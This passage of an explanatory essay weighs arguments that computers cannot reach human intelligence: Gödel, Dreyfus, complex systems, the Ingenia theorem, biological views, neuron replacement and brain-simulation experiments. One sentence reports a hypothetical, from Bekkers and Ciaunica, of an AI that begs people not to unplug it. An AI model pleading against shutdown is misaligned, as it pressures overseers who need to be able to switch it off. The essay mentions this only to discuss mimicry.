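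A contest may never settle the matter because, as Aaronson objects, nobody can score the ability to "just see" that the axioms of set theory are consistent. But researchers could score part of that ability by giving people and programs unfamiliar sets of axioms, some with a hidden contradiction, and asking which are consistent. Anyone could confirm a contradiction by deriving it, and mathematicians could prove many of the other sets consistent from stronger axioms they already accept. If people have an insight that no program can have, they should eventually do better than every program. Frege and Church each proposed axioms that turned out to be contradictory, which is not encouraging. A supporter of Penrose might reply that a program could get every answer right without really seeing anything. But "seeing" would then mean the experience of grasping a meaning, and lacking that experience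 would not limit what machines can do.

Even if the Gödelian argument succeeded, it would also do little to support the implied claim. It would show that an idealised mathematician can recognise certain truths that a given program cannot prove, and its standard examples are sentences constructed so that the program cannot prove them. Koellner limits his question to mathematical output and explicitly sets aside the ability to be creative. To conclude that machines can't write a great novel or discover a new law of physics, one would have to show that these achievements depend on recognising such truths, and neither incompleteness theorem implies that they do.

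## Is human intelligence impossible to model or to learn from data?

A program that thinks as well as a person could exist without anyone ever being able to write it or train it. The simulation argument concludes only that such a program exists. Critics can therefore accept that brains are physical, and even that thinking is computation, but still deny that anyone can obtain the program. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts objections to language models mainly by whether they make human-level language uncomputable, too slow to compute, or impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data. A surprisingly large number are about learning. He puts LeCun's complaint that language models lack a world model in this group, because a large enough network could hold a world model, and the open question is whether training on text would produce one.

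These arguments don't depend on the hardware. If nobody can write or learn the program, nobody can run it on digital chips, a quantum computer or anything else that runs programs. If someone came across the program by luck, an ordinary computer could run it. The arguments therefore lead to the practical conclusion by claiming that nobody will ever find out how to make computers carry out some step in human thinking. They don't support the direct claim that silicon cannot carry out that step.

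### Dreyfus on skilled know-how

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early argument of this kind in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. Most AI researchers at the time wrote programs that applied explicit rules to symbols. Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not work from rules, even unconscious ones, so there are no rules for a programmer to write down.

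He and his brother Stuart later described how people learn to drive. A beginner follows a rule, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice, the driver also listens to the engine, whose sound is harder to put into a rule. An expert changes gear at the right moment without thinking about it. The brothers concluded that experts have stopped using the beginner's rules rather than memorised them.

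Dreyfus also argued that rules cannot determine what is relevant. For example, the rule "stop at a red light" has exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the driver through. A programmer can add a rule for that case, but the new rule will have exceptions too, and something has to determine which rule applies. If that takes another rule, the list never ends. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they already have a sense of what matters in a situation, which comes from having bodies, needs and a shared way of life.

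His prediction that hand-written rules would not lead to general intelligence has held up well. Programs that worked in small artificial worlds did not extend to ordinary life, and the expert systems of the 1980s were unreliable outside narrow specialities. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project to write common sense down as explicit statements. His team wrote millions of them over several decades, but Cyc did not become generally intelligent.

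Dreyfus was less accurate about the limits of digital computers. He argued that chess masters first see which part of the board matters and only then calculate, so programs that mostly calculated would stop improving. He lost to one such program, Mac Hack, in 1967, and thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second. He also doubted that digital computers could use context to interpret ambiguous language, which language models now do routinely.

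The success of language models still supports part of Dreyfus's view, because nobody wrote rules for resolving ambiguity into them. A computer running a language model follows exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying numbers, and Dreyfus's argument was about rules for the skill itself.

Dreyfus took neural networks more seriously than hand-written rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do. He and his brother told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that the US army trained to spot tanks among trees. It did well, but someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without. The network had learned to recognise the weather. Dreyfus concluded that a network that learned for itself would pick out the features that people do only if it had a human-like body and human needs.

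### Complex systems

Dreyfus left open whether some other method might succeed where rules failed. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, claim that no method ever will. They defend the thesis of their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
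3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Reproducing intelligent behaviour would take a model of the whole system.
5. Therefore, no program can reproduce human intelligence.

"Complex" is a technical term here for systems that exchange energy with their surroundings, react differently in different contexts and evolve, so that even the variables needed to describe them can change. A mechanical watch is complicated but not complex in this sense, and explicit equations capture its behaviour. Conversation is one of Landgrebe and Smith's main examples of a complex system, because each remark changes the context and can change what the speakers want.

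Their evidence for step 4 is that drugs and brain disorders harm thinking even when they disrupt only part of the system. This suggests that a brain needs most of its parts, but it doesn't show that a differently designed system would need the same ones.

### Non-ergodic processes

The mathematical core of the argument is the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over time along a single history equals the average across all possible histories:

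lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) ∫₀<sup>T</sup> X(t) dt = E[X].

If one person rolls a fair die ten thousand times, and ten thousand other people roll a fair die once each, both averages will be close to 3.5. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ, or the average over time never settles, so a single history can be a poor guide to the others.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round, a player's wealth is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But over a long run, a single player has about as many good rounds as bad ones. One of each multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, or a loss of about 5%.

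Suppose everyone starts with £100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three players out of four have lost money.

| Rounds played | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of the typical player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90.00 |
| 10 | £162.89 | £59.05 |
| 100 | about £13,150 | £0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven has at least broken even, and a few enormous winners account for most of the average.

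The gamble shows that an average can mislead, but also that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model. A few lines of code simulate it perfectly, and a learner with complete records of thousands of players could estimate the next player's likely results. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise, because real complex systems lack the recurrent patterns that would make them regular. Their argument then depends on the lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish. Human behaviour has plenty of patterns. Syntax is one of them, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models produce mostly correct syntax.

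### Training and deployment

To train a model *f*, developers reduce its average error on *n* examples,

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>),

where ℓ is the penalty for answering *f*(*x*) when the right answer is *y*. They want the expected penalty on future cases to be low too. The usual theory guarantees this only if the future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. The tank network would have failed as soon as the army used it in different weather. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so some future cases will always fall outside the training distribution, however much data developers collect.

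They are right that the guarantee disappears, but performance may still be good without it. A child who learns to add with numbers below 1,000 can add larger ones, because the method is the same. A network can do this too, but only if it has learned the method rather than just memorised sums. How well a system performs outside its training distribution therefore depends on what it has learned.

Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that such a network may exist without training ever finding it. They also object that the theorem assumes a fixed function and a fixed range of inputs, whereas natural systems keep changing. This second objection is less convincing, because a fixed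 function can respond to changing circumstances if its input includes them.

### The reply to the simulation argument

Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they cannot answer the simulation argument by appealing to a soul. They point out, correctly, that nobody has proved that a computer can simulate every physical system. But their main reply is that simulating a brain would require the equations and the starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and for the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody has these equations or can measure the starting state. They do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had both.

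This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to build an intelligent machine by copying a brain particle by particle. However, it rules out only one way of finding the program, and developers built language models without measuring anyone's brain.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and so would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But people don't have such a model either. An exact simulation of an experienced nurse, given the same sights and sounds, would handle an unexpected emergency as well as the nurse.

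### From "no perfect model" to "no adequate behaviour"

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport objects to the book on the grounds that computers might behave intelligently with imperfect models. Rapaport is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works.

Rapaport first points out that "cannot" in the book could mean either that no known mathematics can model complex systems or that no mathematics ever could. The book's conclusion requires the stronger meaning, but he thinks the evidence supports only the weaker one. The book contains no impossibility proof like the one for the halting problem. It cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who ruled out the revolution in mathematics that such modeling would require. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

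He also doubts that anyone needs a perfect model. The book says self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers don't have it, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be a success. Likewise, a machine only has to fall within the range of human ability, without reproducing any particular brain. Engineers build steam engines, which the book counts among complex systems, without complete mathematical models of them. Rapaport notes that even the complex-systems specialists the book cites call such systems "algorithmic".

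The book argues that approximations should fail because their results "deviate exponentially from reality". This is a problem for long-range forecasts of chaotic systems such as the weather, but less of a problem for an agent that can keep looking and correct itself. A cyclist cannot calculate the bicycle's exact path for the next minute, but can respond to each wobble as it happens.

If a gap between training and deployment ruled out general intelligence, people would not have it either, because they also learn from a limited past and face many situations as adults that their childhood did not include. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence.

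That could reasonably be the missing step, since the description does not mention machines and observers can often judge whether a response was adequate. It also makes the implied claim true almost by definition. But if brains are physical and have this ability, a physical system can cope with a complex world without a complete model of it. Rapaport adds that thinking has to leave out most of the world, because an agent that attended to everything could not act.

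Landgrebe and Smith therefore need to explain why incomplete models are enough for brains but not for programs. They might answer that human brains are partly prepared by a long evolutionary history that no training set contains. They say something similar about practical intelligence, meaning skills that operate below the level of consciousness, for which they think suitable training data could never become available. These skills resemble Dreyfus's know-how. However, robots can now collect data on some practical skills by trying them.

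Evolution produced brains through variation and selection, without a mathematical model of them. So a process can lead to intelligence even if nobody can model the result. Training doesn't require a model of its result either. Whether training can produce human-like intelligence in a feasible time is a separate question, which a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claims to have answered with a proof.

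### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, assume that human thought is a form of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer has perfect data about what people do in different situations, can use any learning method, present or future, and knows that a suitable program exists. The "Ingenia theorem" is that the engineer's task is still intractable.

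A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. A problem of size 100 takes about a million steps if the time is proportional to *n*³, but about 10³⁰ steps if it is proportional to 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

In the formal version of the task, called AI-by-Learning, each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>s</sub> contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. The engineer can draw examples of situations and behaviours from a distribution *D*. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit *K*, for which

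Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>s</sub>| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that must not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. If 4 out of 1,000 possible behaviours were human-like, guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time, and the program would only have to do slightly better. The engineer needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

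The proof is a reduction, which means that it shows how a fast solution to this problem would provide a fast solution to another one that is already known to be intractable. In that other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives strings of binary digits, each with the label 0 or 1. They also receive a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. They have to work out which. Shuichi Hirahara's work of 2022 implies that this is intractable. The reduction then goes as follows:

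1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run M on the examples.
3. Test the program that M produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does clearly better than guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
5. If a perfect program exists, at least one run of M will almost certainly have produced something better than guessing. If no good program exists, M can't have found one. Either way, the answer is almost always right.
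6. This is a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible, so M does not exist.

Repetition makes step 5 work even if M is unreliable. If M has only a 1% chance of success in each run, it will succeed at least once in 500 runs more than 99% of the time.

The obstacle is the search, even when there is enough data. Suppose that some program of at most 100 binary digits predicts every label. By a standard calculation in learning theory, if a learner has 750 random examples, there is a 99% probability that any program of that length that fits them all will also be right on at least 90% of new cases. But there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs to try. The theorem implies that no learning method has a shortcut that always works. Like most results of this kind, it depends on the widely believed but unproven assumption that a large family of problems, called NP-hard, has no fast solution.

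### Which distribution the theorem covers

The proof contains a gap between steps 1 and 2. In step 1, M is a method for learning human behaviour, but in step 2 it has to learn from the strings and labels of an arbitrary case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method might succeed with human behaviour and fail with these artificial cases. The proof works only if *D* can be any distribution that an efficient program can generate. In that case, it shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which is much less surprising, because computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn.

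A class of problems can be intractable even though many of its members are easy. For example, working out whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method if each condition involves only two variables. A proof that human behaviour is hard to learn would therefore have to use facts about human behaviour, and the formal proof does not contain any.

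Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network did so in 2012. The proof would apply equally to the trivial task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

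The 2012 network had a suitable inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some patterns over others. It checked every part of a picture for the same small features, which helps because a cat can appear anywhere in a picture. No bias suits all possible distributions, but some bias might suit human behaviour, and children presumably start with one that does. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that engineers can't find such a bias, not that they will.

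People have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for long algorithms. This is a problem for a defender who might repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any algorithm, so their behaviour includes even the hardest patterns. If the data include people's written working, the patterns may become much easier to learn. Without it, the task becomes unnatural, like trying to predict coded messages without the key, and other people would fail at it too.

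A published reply to this criticism from van Rooij and her co-authors is hard to find, if one exists. The closest thing to one is the point, which Guerzhoy takes from their paper and a social media post by van Rooij, that *D* is not completely arbitrary, because an efficient process must be able to generate it. But efficient processes also generate the output of cryptographic functions, which designers intend to be unpredictable, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is unpredictable in that way. The criticism therefore seems decisive against the proof, though human behaviour could still be very hard to learn for some other reason.

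In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also gives a general reason to doubt that producing human-level language is intractable. The Earth is a physical system that produced people. If no physical process could produce human-level language efficiently, either the standard assumption about hard problems is wrong or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. The argument counts against the idea that minds are infeasible to produce by any means, but it has less force against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not work by imitating examples of human behaviour.

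### Predictions and tests

All three arguments have consequences for systems that learn, even if the proofs and general principles behind them fail.

| Argument | What to expect of learned systems | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus on bodies and needs | Systems without human-like bodies pick out features that people would ignore | Good judgement, by a system without such a body, about what matters in unfamiliar everyday situations |
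| Complex systems | Systems fail on open-ended tests that examiners keep renewing with material from outside the training data | Lasting success on such tests, at the level of capable people |
| Ingenia theorem | Human-likeness breaks down, or training costs explode, as situations become more complex | Human-likeness that survives strict tests of increasingly complex situations, at manageable cost |

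Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Read literally, this is false, because most long sentences are new and language models usually respond to them sensibly. They probably mean new kinds of situation. Success in mathematics may not persuade them either, since a formal system with fixed rules is not complex in their sense. A better test would be to give a machine months of responsibility for something open-ended, such as running a small business, and compare it with people who had the same job and faced the same surprises. Without that comparison, failures that people would also have could be mistaken for evidence against machines.

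They accept that language models still make measurable but smaller gains on tests that exclude material from the training data. They also accept that flaws in existing benchmarks cannot prove their thesis that no machine will ever be generally intelligent, though one clear success would refute it.

van Rooij and colleagues predict that current systems will turn out to be "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They apply this to separate abilities such as language and reasoning, as well as to human thought as a whole. Such tests have exposed many differences between people and machines. But the theorem sets the bar only slightly above chance, and this makes the prediction much bolder. Someone who guessed at random from GPT-3's vocabulary would pick the next token correctly about once in 50,000 attempts, and language models do incomparably better than that.

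They could reply that the theorem is about what happens as situations grow more complex, so a learner may succeed in simple situations and still break down in complex ones, and no single score can refute that. However, they use the theorem to predict the systems of the next few decades, so the breakdown has to appear at the scale of human life. Researchers could look for it by measuring how human-like a system remains as its situation grows from one question to a long conversation, and then to weeks of shared work.

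A system that clearly stopped behaving like a person would not necessarily be less capable. The goal in AI-by-Learning is to do what a person might do, so a machine that found a better treatment or a shorter proof than any person would have found would fail by that standard.

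## Does the missing step need living tissue?

Some critics think a computer could run any program and still lack something that living cells provide. They object to the material itself, so this is the form of the direct claim in which "silicon" is meant most literally. The objection that nobody can write or learn the right program would apply whatever the computer was made of.

Most of these critics are writing about consciousness, though, and a computer that felt nothing might still do everything a person can. A biological view implies a limit on what machines can do only if it includes a difference that affects how well a system performs.

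### What biological views claim

Searle also took a biological position in the 1980 paper that introduced the Chinese Room. Bishop and Nasuto stress in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) that he never ruled out thinking machines. He regarded brains as machines, and he thought anything with "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains" could think too. He compared these powers to the chemistry behind photosynthesis and milk production but did not say what they were. In his argument, they can't affect performance, because the Chinese Room gives perfect answers without them.

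In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, and consciousness by whether it feels like anything to be that system. According to his biological naturalism, only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. One of his reasons is that brains have no sharp boundary between software and hardware. Brain activity constantly changes the brain's wiring and chemistry, and each neuron also has to keep itself alive. But Seth thinks the laws of nature probably allow intelligence without consciousness, so his view sets no limit on how capable a machine could become.

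Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru's 2025 proposal, biological computationalism, is also about consciousness. They accept that brains compute, but think brains do so differently from digital computers in three ways. Brains combine separate events, such as the electrical pulses called spikes, with continuous processes. Activity at every scale, from molecules to the whole brain, affects activity at the others. And limited energy shapes all of this activity. Milinkovic and Aru conclude that the brain's algorithm is inseparable from its material, so artificial consciousness may need a new kind of physical machine.

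Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues against conscious computers without appealing to life:

1. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously, while a computation moves between a finite number of symbols.
2. Voltages count as symbols only if someone decides which range of voltages stands for which symbol.
3. Only a conscious being who already has concepts can make that decision. Lerchner calls this being the "mapmaker".
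4. Computation therefore depends on consciousness and cannot produce it.

Lerchner illustrates step 2 with a device that passes through a fixed sequence of voltages. One person could read the sequence as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and another as market data, and nothing in the voltages makes either reading the right one. He allows that a non-biological machine could be conscious because of its physical make-up, but never because of its program. He also accepts that highly capable artificial general intelligence is possible, but thinks it would be a tool without feelings.

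Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, imagine an AI that mimics human emotion perfectly and begs people not to unplug it. They think experience requires life, so they call AI "at best a functional mimic". But a perfect mimic would, by definition, perform as well as what it mimics.

Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* argues that most proposed links between consciousness and biology don't determine whether AI could be conscious. One exception would be a law of nature that only things with biological states can be conscious.

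Two other arguments do concern capability. In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that processing information takes energy, and that how a system gets and uses energy depends on its material. He concluded that information processing depends on material too, though he admitted this does not strictly follow. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. By one estimate, an artificial neural network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, 25 million times as much.

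A gap that large could make some machines too expensive to run, but it doesn't make them impossible. Engineers can narrow it with neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of neurons and are usually made of silicon. The estimate is also for running a brain-sized network, and a machine might do the same work with a different design.

Seth discusses a related idea called mortal computation. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it outlasts any particular computer, but this requires constant error correction. A mortal computation saves energy by exploiting the quirks of one piece of hardware, and it ends when that hardware does. Brains are so efficient that they may work this way. But Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced the term, has pointed out that immortality also has advantages, since thousands of copies of the same network can learn from different data and then share what they learned, which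 brains can't do.

The other capability argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. As the LessWrong post *Questioning Computationalism* describes it, neurons have to work for their food, as people do in a capitalist economy, and this competition may be essential for intelligence. The post's first reply is that programmers can simulate competition in software, and have done so for decades with genetic algorithms. To defend Dennett's argument against this reply, someone would have to show that competition for real energy produces better thinking than competition for simulated energy.

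### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone drenched. Lerchner's example is a chip that simulates photosynthesis accurately but never makes any glucose. The usual reply is that simulated arithmetic is still arithmetic. A laptop that simulates a pocket calculator really adds the numbers, just as the calculator does.

To decide which of these understanding resembles, we can ask whether a simulation's output could be used in place of the original's. A farmer can't water crops with simulated rain, because crops need physical water. But a shopkeeper can use the total from a simulated calculator, and a ship's captain can steer a course that a simulated navigator worked out, because a total or a course only has to be correct.

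Some things do both kinds of job. Lerchner points out that a mechanical heart pumps blood but does not release the hormones a living heart releases. A brain also releases hormones, and no program can do that without some chemical equipment. But people who worry that machines cannot understand are usually thinking of explanations, predictions and decisions, which are more like sums.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish several relations that can all be called "simulation". A weather model *simulates* a storm because people interpret its variables as pressure and wind. A system *implements* a computation if its physical states change as the computation requires for all relevant inputs. It *realises* the computation if those states are also real divisions in how the system works, rather than groupings that an observer chose.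 It *duplicates* the original if it also has the same physical make-up. An implementation is enough to calculate a sum, but only a duplicate of a storm would make people wet.

This test gives different results for the four senses of "understand". Using knowledge correctly and having a world model are like arithmetic, because their results are useful whatever produced them. Having words tied to things requires contact with those things. A simulated robot in a simulated kitchen has no connection with any real kettle, but a real robot running the same program does. Even Lerchner accepts that sensors and motors can connect symbols to the world in this way.

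The hard case is the experience of grasping a meaning. If that experience is a physical product of the brain, a simulation doesn't produce it, just as simulated rain makes nothing wet. If it is a pattern of causes and effects, a machine with the same pattern has the experience. The slogan about storms assumes the first view without giving a reason. Thagard was more careful. In a passage that Poczobut quotes in *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?*, he compares simulated thinking to simulated ocean waves, which "are not wet", but allows that some future simulations might be conscious.

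Lerchner could object that a calculator doesn't really do arithmetic, because people decide which voltages mean which numbers. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that these labels are conventional. But once engineers have fixed the voltage ranges, whether a transistor switches depends on the device, not on anyone's interpretation. Like Chalmers and Piccinini, they think what the device would do with other inputs rules out most rival descriptions. The dispute hardly matters for capability, because a driverless car can brake for a child whether or not anyone regards its voltages as symbols.

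### Replacing neurons one at a time

In a 1980 reply to Searle, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old cells would have. The person would go on talking as before. Searle's view implies that at some point they would stop meaning anything by their words, which Pylyshyn thought was absurd.

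In the 1990s Chalmers developed the idea into an argument about consciousness known as "fading qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red). If the fully replaced brain has no experiences, they must have disappeared during the replacement. They could have vanished all at once, but then a single neuron would have made the difference between a rich inner life and none. If they faded gradually instead, a person halfway through the process might see only a dull pink at a football match where they used to see bright red, while sincerely insisting that the red was as bright as ever. This person would be rational and attentive, yet completely wrong about their own experience. Chalmers found both options implausible and concluded that the experiences would not change.

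Searle imagined that, as chips replaced more of the brain, a patient might realise they were going blind and try to say so, only to hear their own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replied that this realisation would need a change in the brain's processes, and the chips leave those processes working as before.

The two sides disagree about consciousness, but a claim about capability requires a third position.

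| Neurons replaced | Silicon is enough | Experience needs tissue | Performance needs tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing changes | Behaviour is the same, and experience changes little or not at all | The chip already misses something, but the effect is too small to notice |
| Half | Nothing changes | Behaviour is the same, but experience has faded without the person reporting it | Memory, speech or judgement is measurably worse |
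| All | The person thinks and feels as before | The person behaves as before and feels nothing | The brain works badly or not at all |

The thought experiment's conclusion about capability doesn't rely on intuitions about strange cases. If a chip gives its neighbours exactly the signals that the old neuron would have given, including any changes due to learning, the neighbours will respond as before. The same is true after each further replacement, until all 86 billion neurons are chips. The muscles still receive the same signals as before, so the person speaks, writes and solves problems just as well. Anyone who grants that such chips are possible must therefore give up the claims in the last column of the table.

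### Where a biological view can resist

One can resist Chalmers's argument by rejecting his judgement about what is plausible. Seth cites the philosopher Ned Block, who objects that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on its material, then replacing the material would change the experience, and the person might not notice, because people don't always notice changes in their experience. This is a reasonable defence of biological consciousness, but it grants that the person's behaviour stays the same.

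The other way is to deny that the chips could exist. According to Seth, the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao both argue that neurons do much more than exchange electrical signals, so a silicon part would inevitably behave differently. One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes through cell membranes. A chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Seth adds that some of a neuron's electrical spikes seem to protect it from the build-up of harmful molecules. The timing of its spikes would then depend partly on its metabolism, which a chip doesn't have.

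Cao's explanation is that evolution built mental functions on top of whatever cells were already doing, so the functions came to depend on many accidental details. Something similar happened in the 1990s when the engineer Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Seth describes how some of these circuits relied on their exact position relative to the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. This meant nobody could expect a circuit to work when copied to another chip.

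These are good reasons to doubt that a simple chip could replace a neuron, but they don't show that performance needs living tissue. The mechanism in Thompson's best-known circuit depended on its material, but the ability to tell a low tone from a high one did not, since ordinary circuits do this easily.

A digital part could also track more than spikes. It could store the level of harmful molecules and fire when a neuron would have fired to protect itself. Nitric oxide is harder to track, but it diffuses smoothly, so a coarse map of its concentration may be accurate enough. Campero and colleagues make a similar point about the complaint that neuroscientists pay too much attention to spikes. They say one can interpret it as an objection to conscious machines, or just as advice about what the right algorithm has to include.

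Seth rightly warns against drawing conclusions from imaginary chips that may be physically impossible. But even if perfect chips can't be made, slightly imperfect ones might not make thinking noticeably worse. Brains already cope with random noise and the loss of some cells, though nobody knows how much error they would tolerate in every cell at once.

He also describes a way to make the question empirical. Engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because the fine detail adds nothing to their predictions. Researchers can now measure how much the fine detail of a given system adds to predictions about it. If large-scale brain activity proved predictable without the chemistry of single cells, a digital part could leave that chemistry out.

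### Experiments on digital copies and replacement parts

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London estimated in 2021 how hard it is to copy what one neuron does. They used a detailed computer model of a large cell from a rat's cortex, including the branches that receive its inputs. They sent random input to thousands of points on the model and trained artificial neural networks to predict whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict this accurately. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

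A single neuron is therefore far more complicated than an artificial neuron, though it may not be quite as complicated as the number of layers suggests. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same model using fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier networks had needed millions. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would still need almost 10¹⁵ adjustable numbers, several hundred times as many as a language model with a trillion. Both studies copied a computer model of a neuron that leaves out nitric oxide and most of the cell's metabolism. They are evidence about how large a digital replacement for a neuron would have to be, but they don't test whether one would work.

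The most complete digital copy of a brain so far is a fruit fly's. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections, based on a wiring diagram that other researchers had traced from microscope images. Every model neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up incoming signals, gradually losing charge and firing when it reaches a threshold. When Shiu's team activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would respond and which were needed to extend the feeding tube. The team checked such predictions by switching neurons on or off in living flies, and about nine in ten were right.

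Other researchers soon extended this work:

- Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) combined the wiring of the fly's visual system with training on a motion-detection task. The resulting model agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies of living flies.
- Felix Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a whole-brain model on Intel's Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips, much faster than on conventional computers.
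- The company Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it had connected the fly brain model to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed. Separate software turned a few of the brain's outputs into leg movements, so the brain model was responsible for only part of the behaviour.

The fly results count against the idea that brain function always depends on fine biological detail, since a model with no metabolism and identical neurons predicted so much. But the behaviors it predicted are mostly short reflexes. The 2024 model does not learn, and it has no hormones or hunger, although hunger strongly affects whether a real fly eats. Biologists published the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet built a complete working copy of even this animal, which has only 302 neurons.

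Memory prostheses come closer to replacing tissue. In 2011 Theodore Berger and colleagues trained rats to remember which of two levers they had pressed. The team recorded signals passing between two areas of the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form memories, and built a mathematical model that predicted the second area's activity from the first's. When they disrupted the connection with a drug, the rats' memory got worse. It improved when electrodes delivered the pattern the model predicted.

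Robert Hampson and colleagues tried a similar method in 2018 with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Patients saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. When the electrodes delivered each patient's own predicted pattern, memory improved by about 37% over the patient's baseline, and by about 35% in a test with a longer delay. In a 2024 study of 14 patients, the same group used fixed patterns for categories of image instead. Memory changed noticeably in about 22% of cases, sometimes for the worse.

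All these devices send signals into living tissue, which then does most of the storing and recalling of the memory. In the human studies, the tissue was still performing the function that the model predicted, so the device assisted it rather than replacing it. The rat experiment is better evidence because the drug had disrupted the natural connection, and it suggests that a computed signal can do part of the job of a living one.

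Another group of experiments compares tissue directly with programs. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game *Pong*. Electrical pulses indicated where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal after a hit and a random one after a miss. Within minutes, rallies grew longer, although the cultures still usually missed after a hit or two.

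Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues later compared the cultures with three standard learning algorithms. Given as much practice as the cultures had in 20 minutes, the algorithms improved less. The tissue had a functional advantage, but it was in how quickly these particular systems learned. With more practice, algorithms of this kind play *Pong* far better than any culture has. The program EfficientZero reached better than average human scores across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, so better algorithms can close much of the gap without changing the material.

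### The test that would settle it

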